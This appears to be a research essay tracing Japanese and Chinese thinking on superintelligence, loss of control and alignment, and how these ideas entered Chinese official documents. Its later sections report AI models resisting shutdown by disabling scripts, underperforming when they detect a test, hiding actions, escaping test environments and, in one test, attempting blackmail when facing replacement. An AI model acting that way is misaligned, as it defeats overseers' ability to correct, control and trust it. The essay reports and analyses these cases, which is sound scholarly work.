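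In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement that humanity's most promising future is one in which humans, AIs and other intelligences flourish together and protect one another. The manifesto's announcement contrasts this vision with a Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment, and refers to Japan's tradition of accepting robots as companions. Early signatories included Shun-ichi Amari, a pioneer of neural network theory, and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase.

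One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment problem first, since an unaligned one would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implies more work on alignment and doesn't promise equality. That reply is sensible, but the announcement does call for "equal coexistence with AI". The defence works better for the 2024 proposal, which is explicitly a plan for what to do if control fails.

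Coexistence is not a uniquely Japanese aim either. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), by the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi and colleagues, appeared two months before the manifesto and proposes that humans and superintelligence design their shared values together. Zeng had spoken at the Yokohama meeting, so either group could have influenced the other.

### Would a superintelligence become kind?

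If people can't control a superintelligence, their survival depends on what it wants. In February 2025 Yamakawa proposed the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", which holds that some advanced AIs may, under certain conditions, come to value humans and other living things. In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, he writes that AIs will at first need people to maintain their hardware and supply power, so harming people would be against their own interest. That dependence will fade as they become more capable, and if they have not developed benevolent values by then, nothing will protect humanity. He therefore wants to speed up the growth of machine ethics and, in the meantime, keep moderate controls in place, because very strict ones would give an AI a reason to escape them.

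Yamakawa says plainly that the hypothesis is unproven. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he gives a practical reason for adopting it: without some possibility of benevolent convergence, human efforts would be futile. This is a reason to hope but doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. His argument also leaves out two possibilities he mentioned in 2024, that people might stop development or find a new method of control.

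How much effort the hypothesis deserves depends on the chance of keeping control of a superintelligence. If that chance is c, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would be benevolent with probability b, people survive with probability c + (1 − c)b. Suppose that moving researchers from control to machine ethics cuts c by a quarter and doubles b from 0.1 to 0.2. If c starts at 0.4, the probability of survival falls slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44. If c starts at 0.1, it rises from 0.19 to about 0.26. Yamakawa's programme therefore makes most sense to someone who already thinks control is very unlikely.

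The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine can be highly intelligent without being kind. The American computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses it in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) to answer the argument that superintelligence should be benevolent because people have grown less violent as they became more advanced. He later signed Yamakawa's manifesto, which is consistent, since a person can hope for a benevolent machine without expecting intelligence to make it benevolent.

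Yamakawa accepts that the orthogonality thesis is a difficulty. *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024) suggests two ways round it. A superintelligence might learn altruism because it has to survive in a society, or it might arrive at altruism by exploring values. Orthogonality doesn't rule out either, because it is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. But a society of AIs could develop rules that protect only its members, much as human laws against murder don't protect chickens. A machine that explores values freely could also settle on other values. And Bostrom argues that agents protect their present goals, which suggests that many would not explore at all.

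*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions that last point. It describes living things as having many competing values that keep one another from extremes, and finds a similar variety in language models, which learn from texts written from many points of view. If advanced AI stays like this, it may be less likely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, though its mixture of values might not be kind. It would also weaken Yamakawa's premise that a superintelligence will put its own survival first, which is part of the reason for his programme.

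### A funded institute and unpaid volunteers

The Japanese government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, after international talks on AI governance. Its main concerns differ from ALIGN's. In a presentation, the Institute (2025) gave examples of serious harm that included a fine for a lawyer who had used AI, a man's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and software that labelled people as gorillas. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definition doesn't name loss of control, though this could fall under the "physical" risks it mentions. The Institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart, and the Japanese government plans to double the Institute's staff.

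Independent groups have far less. Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, puts the Institute's budget at $56 million and estimates that everyone else together employs the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. Volunteers helped put on about 80 events in a year. The groups look mainly to foreign funders, but of the 20 to 25 grant applications that people close to Koskinen made in 2026, only small ones for venue fees succeeded. The technical safety conference that began in Tokyo in 2024 moved to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and is asking for $2.1 million, which creates an interest in showing need. Koskinen acknowledges this and has published the figures behind the estimates.

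In January 2026, ALIGN gave Yamakawa's programme a permanent place by opening an "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter", with him as chair and a council drawn largely from Japanese universities and companies.

### Why Japan has played a small part

Takahashi said in 2024 that Japan had paid relatively little attention to long-term AI risks and had few alignment researchers. Members of the community have offered cultural reasons, such as friendly robots in comics, polytheistic beliefs, reluctance to contradict superiors, and a preference for concrete cases over abstract argument. They have also offered practical ones: most of the debate is in English, politicians have little to read in Japanese, and researchers who can't find a paid position leave the field.

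These explanations come from a few dozen people at most, who are describing their own difficulties and have not compared Japan with other countries. Several, such as the difficulty of taking an enormous risk seriously, would apply almost anywhere. The cultural explanations also conflict. Koskinen thinks Japanese culture favours caution about technology, which should help AGI safety efforts. In 2017 Yamakawa cited Astro Boy and Doraemon as robots who live alongside people, but Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, also drew the computers that destroy the last five cities.

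The practical reasons are better supported, because people can point to failed grant applications and a conference that left. Language probably matters too, since Rogers knew of nobody else in Japan working on safety. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Bostrom's book was available in Japanese about six years before ALIGN existed.

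## Do Chinese philosophers have their own arguments about superintelligence?

CITIC Press in Beijing published a Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, a year after the English original and two years before the Japanese edition. Most of the Chinese arguments discussed here came later. Other foreign warnings had reached China before 2015, so hardly any Chinese author on this subject can be graded "no contact".

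### What Chinese readers already had

Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which includes the story of the monkey's paw, appeared in Chinese in 1978. In the 1980s, philosophers such as Tong Tianxiang debated whether an intelligent machine could count as a subject that knows things, a question close to the Soviet one of whether machines think. There is no known warning about loss of control from that debate. The Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines, taught at universities in Wuhan and Xiamen in the late 2000s. Science and Technology Daily (June 2014) discussed Stephen Hawking's warning about AI within days of its broadcast on American television.

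A blog post probably reached more people than any of these. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), William Wang (2015) recounts that the American blogger Tim Urban published a long article on superintelligence in January 2015, and that a translation made in February spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. Wang, an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether such theories were science or junk, and complained that Urban's hand-drawn charts were not based on real data.

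Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said in 2015 that some people expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take two years, and that the longest forecast was thirty. Bostrom and a colleague had surveyed experts about exactly those two periods, and both Urban and *Superintelligence* reported the survey. Jiang almost certainly got the figures from one of those two sources, directly or at second hand.

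### A machine that can rewrite its rules

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published an essay in 2018 on near and distant worries about AI. Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, introduced it to English readers by asking whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China". Zhao's near worries are self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons and weaker relationships between people. His distant worry is superintelligence, which he regards as an existential risk.

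Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that the danger of AI comes from self-consciousness rather than ability. A machine that can reflect on its own system would know how to remake that system with new rules. If it also invented a language as capable as human language, it could do anything it wanted. It would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because Zhao thinks all hostility is based on them, and he therefore concludes that people should fear a machine that becomes like them more than one that is merely clever.

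How much this differs from the English-language argument depends on what "self-consciousness" means. If it means being able to model and change one's own program, Omohundro's chess robot has it too. If it means inner experience, the robot shows that a machine can resist its makers without it. The point about human values is harder to reconcile with alignment research, which mostly tries to give machines those values. Lem's steel mill has no human desires and still ruins its competitors, so leaving out human desires doesn't make a machine safe. But a machine that learned ambition or resentment from people would have reasons for conflict that the steel mill lacks.

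Zhao proposes several safeguards. Plentiful energy would remove one reason for people and machines to compete, and a built-in bomb would destroy any AI that tried to modify its programming. According to Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao proposes the bomb again in his 2022 book, along with a world political order based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". This order would have the authority to limit dangerous behaviour everywhere.

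Omohundro's chess robot could get round the bomb by building a second agent, and Bostrom's paperclip maker would find a use for any amount of energy. Zhao's political proposal, a *tianxia* system, addresses a real difficulty, because one country's ban doesn't bind the others. But he had been arguing for such a system since 2005, and AI gave him another reason to do so.

In *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits"), the philosopher Qin Zizhong objects instead that Zhao only defines human self-consciousness, without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin suggests looking for a connected ordering of values that includes both what the system values in itself and what it values in its goals. This would at least give Zhao's warning a threshold that people could check, although a capable machine might have reasons to hide the result.

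### Obedient servants and unwilling ones

Jiang sorts the dangers by how soon they will arrive. Unemployment and AI weapons come first, then machines that escape control. He says an ultimate threat would remain even if engineers prevented all of these. If machines did all the work and always obeyed, people would have nothing they needed to do. Jiang expects that they would then lose their abilities and their reasons for living, and that a civilisation dependent on AI would decay as a result.

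None of the three core claims covers this, and successful alignment would make it more likely. Jiang credits the idea to Isaac Asimov's fiction, and Čapek's play already contained a version of it. The step from idleness to decay is weak. Many people who don't need to work still raise children, play music and study, though they live among others who must work.

Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, reached a more practical conclusion in a 2018 article for the China Computer Federation's magazine. He argued that nobody should pursue "strong AI", meaning a machine with a mind and self-awareness, even if it is possible. Such a machine would have no reason to serve people as a tool, he reasoned, and people could not be sure that its interests matched theirs. He also held that mainstream research had never aimed at strong AI, and he quoted the Oxford computer scientist Michael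 Wooldridge, who saw little progress towards it.

Zhou's forecast now looks poor if judged by performance, since language models do a wide range of mental work although few of their makers set out to build a mind. The moral argument is independent of the forecast, but it applies only to a machine with a mind, so it gives no reason to stop building very capable systems that lack one. Zeng and Sun (2023) later asked the Chinese public the same two questions in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*.

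Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, sees a similar conflict between intelligence and obedience. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him as saying that machines need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so people can't make them obey completely. Wiener said almost the same about slaves in 1960. In 2022 Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary.

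### From a superbrain to moral AI

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was more hopeful. According to Logogram, he argued in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevents engineers from reproducing the brain's function, and that electronic parts are faster than living ones. Such machines could also run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. Huang expected the result to be a "superbrain" that would surpass people. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its further evolution, but admitted that it might be a devil instead of an angel. He ended with a line from Turing, translated into Classical Chinese.

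By 2021 Huang was writing about safety. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang, Duan et al., 2021), which he co-wrote, traces the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable consciousness. Logogram finds the paper's discussion of values incoherent. The paper proposes evolutionary algorithms, moves on to reinforcement learning and the accumulation of values, and then concludes that only a full emulation of the brain would work.

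This odd sequence probably comes from Bostrom's chapter on giving values to machines, which covers evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning, the gradual accretion of values and, later, brain emulation, in that order. Liu and colleagues also recommend "motivation selection", Bostrom's name for shaping a machine's goals instead of limiting what it can do. The passage looks like a compressed version of his survey with most of the reasoning left out.

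Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. Logogram points out that the academy he led has produced little safety research.

Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closest to the modern argument about goals. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says that a superintelligence's abilities could turn even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. A one-degree error in direction puts a walker less than two metres off course after 100 metres, but an aircraft about 17 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres. If Russell is right about what optimisers do to values left out of their goals, this comparison understates the danger.

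Zeng also expects learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, to fail with a superintelligence. Because such a machine may become self-aware, he wants it to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, and he thinks the world should slow down to make that possible. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* described the speech as a sign of concern about catastrophic risk among the Chinese elite.

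Zeng and Zhao therefore want nearly opposite things. Zhao fears a machine that picks up human emotions and values, while Zeng fears one that only follows rules from outside. Zeng's proposal needs a way to encourage empathy without the rest of human psychology, and a way to tell real altruism from good behaviour that lasts only while people can punish the machine. In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng also worries that an AI able to evolve might learn to exploit human limitations, and he questions Turing's idea that a machine which behaves intelligently is intelligent.

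| Thinker | Can machines surpass people? | Why people might lose control | Is a badly stated goal the problem? | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Yes, if self-conscious | The machine rewrites its rules | No | Import with adaptation |
| Jiang | Yes | Revolt; people also decay if the machines obey | No | Import with adaptation |
| Zhou Zhihua | Perhaps, but not by existing methods | A mind has no reason to serve | No | Own elaboration of a common source |
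| Huang | Yes | People can't understand or govern it | In part | Plain import (2021 paper) |
| Zeng | Yes | Outside rules and feedback fail | Yes | Import with adaptation |

Zhao and Zhou come to the same conclusion about loss of control as Omohundro, but they reach it by asking what a machine with a mind would want. Someone who thinks machines will never be conscious can therefore dismiss their arguments but not Omohundro's.

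### No supreme place for humans

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, began bringing AI scientists and philosophers together in late 2017. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* describes the resulting Chinese volume, which was published in March 2020 and had 17 contributors, including Zhao and Zeng. An English edition followed in 2021.

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Song argues that none of China's main traditions puts humans above the rest of nature. In Confucian thought, people stand between heaven and earth and should learn nature's laws and live by them. Daoism holds that people and the universe are one. Buddhism teaches that all sentient beings are equal and that nothing lasts. The *I Ching*, or "Book of Changes", which influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats change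 as the normal condition of the world.

Song draws two conclusions from this. The first is that people can be calm about AI, because they have always lived with beings more capable than themselves in some respects. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. The second is that respect for natural ways of life may require people to guide AI and sometimes suppress it, because AI is not a natural development. The conclusions differ on whether AI is part of the natural order or disturbs it, and the premise about human rank doesn't settle that question.

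It doesn't justify calm about extinction either. Someone can object to killing every whale without believing that whales rank above other animals. A Buddhist who values all sentient beings equally has a strong reason to protect eight billion humans, whatever the machine's moral standing. Believing that nothing is permanent may help people accept a loss, but it doesn't give them a reason to cause one.

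Song's generalisation is also too broad. Li Chenyang, another contributor, quotes the Confucian philosopher Xunzi (third century BCE), who called humans the most precious things under heaven because they have a sense of what is right and can form communities. Li thinks AI is putting an end to such claims of human uniqueness, since machines can coordinate too. He welcomes this because he thinks humans never had a fixed essence to be alienated from. But he wants advanced AI to have benefiting humanity as its primary goal, so he does not accept human replacement even though he gives up human uniqueness.

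Li offers two Confucian models for achieving that. Mencius believed people are born with a compassionate heart, so engineers might install an overriding principle against causing harm. Xunzi believed people become moral by learning social rules, so engineers might write rules for machines as they do for driverless cars. Li notes that machines of the second kind would pursue their assigned goals whatever those goals were, which is the premise of the goal misspecification problem. He proposes combining the two models by requiring the rules to be consistent with the principle. But a principle against harm can also be badly specified. Lem's regulator, for example, breaks no obvious rule when it promotes a tooth medicine.

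Even a single Daoist book, the *Zhuangzi*, can support both attitudes. In it, a gardener carries water in a jar and refuses to use an irrigation machine, because he believes ingenious devices make people's minds ingenious and spoil their simplicity. Li thinks the gardener is right only if simplicity is essential to being human, and Li doubts that it is. In *物物而不物於物* ("using things without being used by them"), Lu (2025) reads the *Zhuangzi* as a warning about AI and alienation.

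Song's other theme is self-cultivation. She reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that people can build moral machines without first becoming more reflective and responsible themselves. Better people might well take fewer risks, but they can still misstate a machine's goal.

Modern Chinese writers also combine these traditions with foreign ones. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei argue that the Way should govern technique, and that not everything possible ought to be done. They want to ensure that people have "human uses", a phrase that also appears in the Chinese title of Wiener's 1950 book.

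### Doubters and new work

Song says that many Chinese philosophers don't expect machines to exceed human intelligence. The sociologist Yu Hai of Fudan University gave one reason in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017). Replying to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, Yu argued that machines have intelligence but no consciousness, and that they could end humanity only if they were conscious. An algorithm may predict what people like without understanding why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. But Lem's regulator is dangerous even if it lacks consciousness and this kind of understanding. Yu also trusted future people not to let their creation destroy them, which assumes they would see the danger in time.

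Yu and Jiang debated two natural scientists at a round table in the same newspaper. Yu listed earlier blows to human pride from Copernicus, Marx and Freud. This list comes from Freud, who named Darwin rather than Marx.

Yuan Wei also draws on Marx, but for a different kind of reassurance. *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* argues that AI's risks come from how people use it, which depends on a society's mode of production. Kolman had argued much the same in Moscow, and Dneprov's Suema is a counterexample to Yuan's argument as well.

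Han (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or destroy people. Han remains positive, arguing that people who improve AI also improve themselves and can now consciously take part in their own evolution. This helps only if people improve fast enough, which isn't guaranteed.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use evolution and game theory in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* to argue that humans and intelligent machines could live together in harmony. Whether game theory supports this depends on whether people have enough power to retaliate against a machine that betrays them. Suppose cooperation earns a machine 3 points a year, while betrayal earns 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards because people retaliate. Over three years, the machine gets 9 points by cooperating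 and 7 by betraying. If people can't retaliate and betrayal earns 5 every year, the machine gets 15 by betraying.

Work from 2025 and 2026 engages more directly with current research abroad. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University compares responses to catastrophic risk, including "scientist AI" and "superalignment", both proposals from North America. In a November 2025 article in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China*, Yang argues that the path from narrow AI to superintelligence has breaks in it, for instance where a tool becomes an agent. If he is right, a safety method that works on tools may fail without much warning. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), he also considers whether a superintelligence might solve old philosophical problems about existence.

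In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (2025), Xie separates two claims that Yu had joined. Xie doubts that AI can replace people, but thinks a system that can't judge which ends are worth pursuing could still be misused to destroy them. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Wong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, accepts the argument about misaligned AI much as English-language authors present it.

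Other philosophers think their colleagues are too defensive. Sun, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *哲学AI* ("Philosophical AI"), criticise those who try to keep humans and machines separate by insisting that they differ in their very being. They want philosophers to supply concepts for AI's development and to use AI in their own work. The paper includes a debate between Sun and an AI agent modelled on a well-known living philosopher. Zhang is president of Microsoft AI Asia and Jia was an intern there, so both had a professional interest in philosophers working with AI.

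## How did loss of control and alignment enter Chinese official and scientific documents?

Chinese officials asked for "controllable" (可控) AI years before any of them wrote about AI escaping control (失控, "out of control" or "loss of control"). Someone can worry about one without the other, although the two terms look closely related. The main official texts are a development plan, a set of ethics norms, a diplomatic initiative, three editions of a safety framework, and a speech by China's president, Xi Jinping.

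| Date | Text | Chinese wording | What the passage says |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | 安全、可靠、可控 | AI should develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | 始终处于人类控制之下 | People may stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | 始终处于人类控制之下 | AI must always remain under human control |
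| September 2024 | Safety framework 1.0 | 脱离控制 | Future AI might compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | Safety framework 2.0 | 防范失控 | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | 防范失控 | Measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology |
| September 2026 | Safety framework 3.0 | 安全对齐, 自我递归提升 | Poor "safety alignment" is a flaw in models, and recursive self-improvement needs watching |

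### What "controllable" used to mean

The 2017 plan's word for control has several meanings. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A related slogan, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), has the last of these meanings. It calls for technology that no foreign supplier can cut off, and a Chinese model would meet that standard even if it disabled its own off switch.

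The slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" is poor evidence of concern about AI escaping control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* takes a 2025 essay on technology and security as a sign of such concern because the essay repeats the slogan. But officials had already been using it about AI for eight years, so it may not have meant anything new in the essay.

The 2021 ethics norms, written by an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, came closer to the modern worry about losing control of AI. Two years earlier, the committee had called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*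 (2026) includes both quotations. Like Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power, the norms and the speech assume that the machine will not interfere with being shut down.

Xi's 2026 statement that AI must always remain under human control repeated wording from 2021 and 2023. His use of 失控 ("loss of control") was newer. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi applied the term specifically to AI, although he had used it in January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

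### Three editions of a framework

The idea of a system that resists correction entered official writing through TC260, a committee that sets cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The introduction to its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), as reproduced by the European standards project SESEC, presents the framework as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control.

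Acquiring resources is on Bostrom's list of goals that many agents would share, but the passage leaves out his reason for expecting this. It mentions self-awareness instead, which is closer to the philosopher Zhao Tingyang's explanation. By the test used in this report, the first edition has the theme of loss of control but not the mechanism. The theme could have come from Bostrom, Zhao or a film.

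In the second edition, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, which recalls Good's intelligence explosion, and the principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance (China Daily). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that "loss of control" in this edition also covers knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons getting into the wrong hands. For AI itself, TC260 recommended that humans keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, though a one-click switch helps much less against a system that has a reason to disable it than against one that malfunctions.

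The third edition, released on 14 September 2026 according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes models doing that. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models in these reports detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of test environments to improve their scores and entered real outside systems.

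The main text also gives a reason, which is that a model may break rules, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, and deceive its evaluators in order to complete a task. TC260 warns in a later passage on cyberattacks that an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack a computer system on its own. This is Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, now supported by real cases, and these warnings do not require AI to be self-aware. The preface adds that AI has begun to show self-accelerating improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement go beyond what they can foresee and control.

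The older meaning of control is still in use. In its chapter on risks inherent in AI, TC260 discusses models that refuse to shut down and, a few pages later, lists the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

The order of these texts suggests that the phrase "prevent loss of control" passed from the committee to President Xi. It appeared in the second edition ten months before Xi used it in Shanghai, and the third edition then borrowed whole sentences from his speech. But 失控 is also an everyday word for a skidding car or a spreading fire, so Xi's speechwriters could have thought of it without the standards document.

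### Alignment as a training method

The Chinese for "align", 对齐, ordinarily means to line things up, such as columns of text. It is hard to establish who first used 价值对齐 ("value alignment") for AI, but one early and prominent case is the work of Zhu Songchun, who returned to Beijing in 2020 after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a 2022 article in *Science Robotics*, Zhu and colleagues described a game in which a person commands robot scouts crossing a minefield. The robots don't know how much the commander values speed compared with exploring the area or collecting resources. They propose moves, explain them, and work out the commander's priorities from the replies. Russell's uncertain robot faces a similar problem, but this experiment was about teamwork rather than shutdown.

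The vocabulary spread in 2023. The American writer Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in Chinese under a title meaning "human-machine alignment" (人机对齐). In October, Ji Jiaming and colleagues, in a group led from Peking University, published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. They separated "forward alignment", or training a system to follow human intentions and values, from "backward alignment", or checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. Their four aims for alignment were robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Controllability here means that the machine must stay open to human oversight and correction, regardless of who manufactured it.

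Days later, at a summit in Britain, the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This appears to be one of the first texts backed by the Chinese government to use "alignment" in its technical sense, though it was an international document negotiated in English.

By January 2026, "alignment" was a routine term. That month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety governance. The report says that traditional security cannot handle the failure of value alignment (价值对齐失效) or technological loss of control (技术失控). It describes "safety alignment" (安全对齐) as a stage of training in which developers show the model examples of safe answers, have it compare safe answers with unsafe ones, and use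 a reward model to score groups of its replies.

Chinese documents often use "alignment" for something narrower than the problem Bostrom and Russell described. The third edition of TC260's framework mentions "value alignment" in connection with false or biased training data, which may make a model inaccurate or lead it to produce illegal content. In China, illegal content includes much political speech. A chatbot that declines every forbidden subject may therefore count as well aligned even if nobody has tested how it responds to being turned off. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT itself wrote in a November 2025 report that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

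### Who carried the ideas

The first route was through translated books. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Chinese first, followed by Russell's *Human Compatible* in about 2020 and later by Christian's book. These translations made the ideas available in Chinese, but they don't establish that any official read them. The later routes are easier to document.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) names four founders: Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants signed a joint statement that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the signatories added that some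 existing systems had the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. In April 2026 the group turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse, where the danger comes from people.

CAICT's January report refers to two of these joint statements. Its footnotes attribute the shutdown figures to Palisade Research, an American group that found OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials even when instructed to allow it. The report also describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, attempted blackmail in 84% of cases. CAICT took its methods for detecting deceptive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the British group Apollo Research. Chinese laboratories have also run experiments on misbehaving agents, but the best-known cases in the report are foreign.

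Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, contributes to Chinese work on AI risk and reports on it in English. Three of its staff co-wrote the Peking University survey. In July 2025, it also wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets warning levels for self-replication, strategic deception and AI research that runs without human control. The laboratory's staff then tested 18 leading models against these levels. Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese views on AI risk comes from Concordia AI's newsletters. Their writers take care to report evidence of indifference, but they also want Chinese and foreign experts to cooperate and are involved in the events they cover.

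Some scientists had more direct access to senior officials. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At a conference that July, he warned that once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and humans may no longer be able to predict or control it. The preface to the third edition of the framework expresses the same worry in similar words. But Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before the conference, and it isn't publicly known whether he raised them with the Politburo. Also in July, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who often warns about superintelligence, met Shanghai's party secretary and a vice minister of science. The official accounts of those meetings don't specify which risks they discussed.

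Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report on AI governance in November 2025 for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. The report discusses loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. Zeng, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan also hold leading positions in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that appeared in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, regard its arrival as pivotal. A planning official has confirmed that its members founded it with government support.

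Official Chinese writing on loss of control drew on foreign work through too many documented routes to count as an independent origin. It is best graded as an import with adaptation. The explanation of how control could be lost and most of the evidence came from abroad, and Chinese institutions put them alongside their own concerns about illegal content and foreign suppliers.

### How much does Beijing mean it?

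The subject has reached higher levels of government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work, and that he warned against reckless competition. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who told its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk and ask developers to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour.

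In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for early warning and emergency response systems, as well as measures against loss of control. These calls take up a few sentences of a speech mostly about growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries. The word 安全 means both safety and security, and the official English version translates it both ways. So when Xi asks for AI to be 安全, he could be thinking of a model that doesn't follow instructions or a foreign model used against China. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as foreign researchers understand it.

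CAICT's November 2025 report is the clearest evidence that loss of control is a low priority. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates loss of control to a self-aware general AI "medium-low" because, although the harm would be extremely severe, it is unlikely in the near term. Chatbot data leaks rank higher, at medium, though the harm is fairly small.

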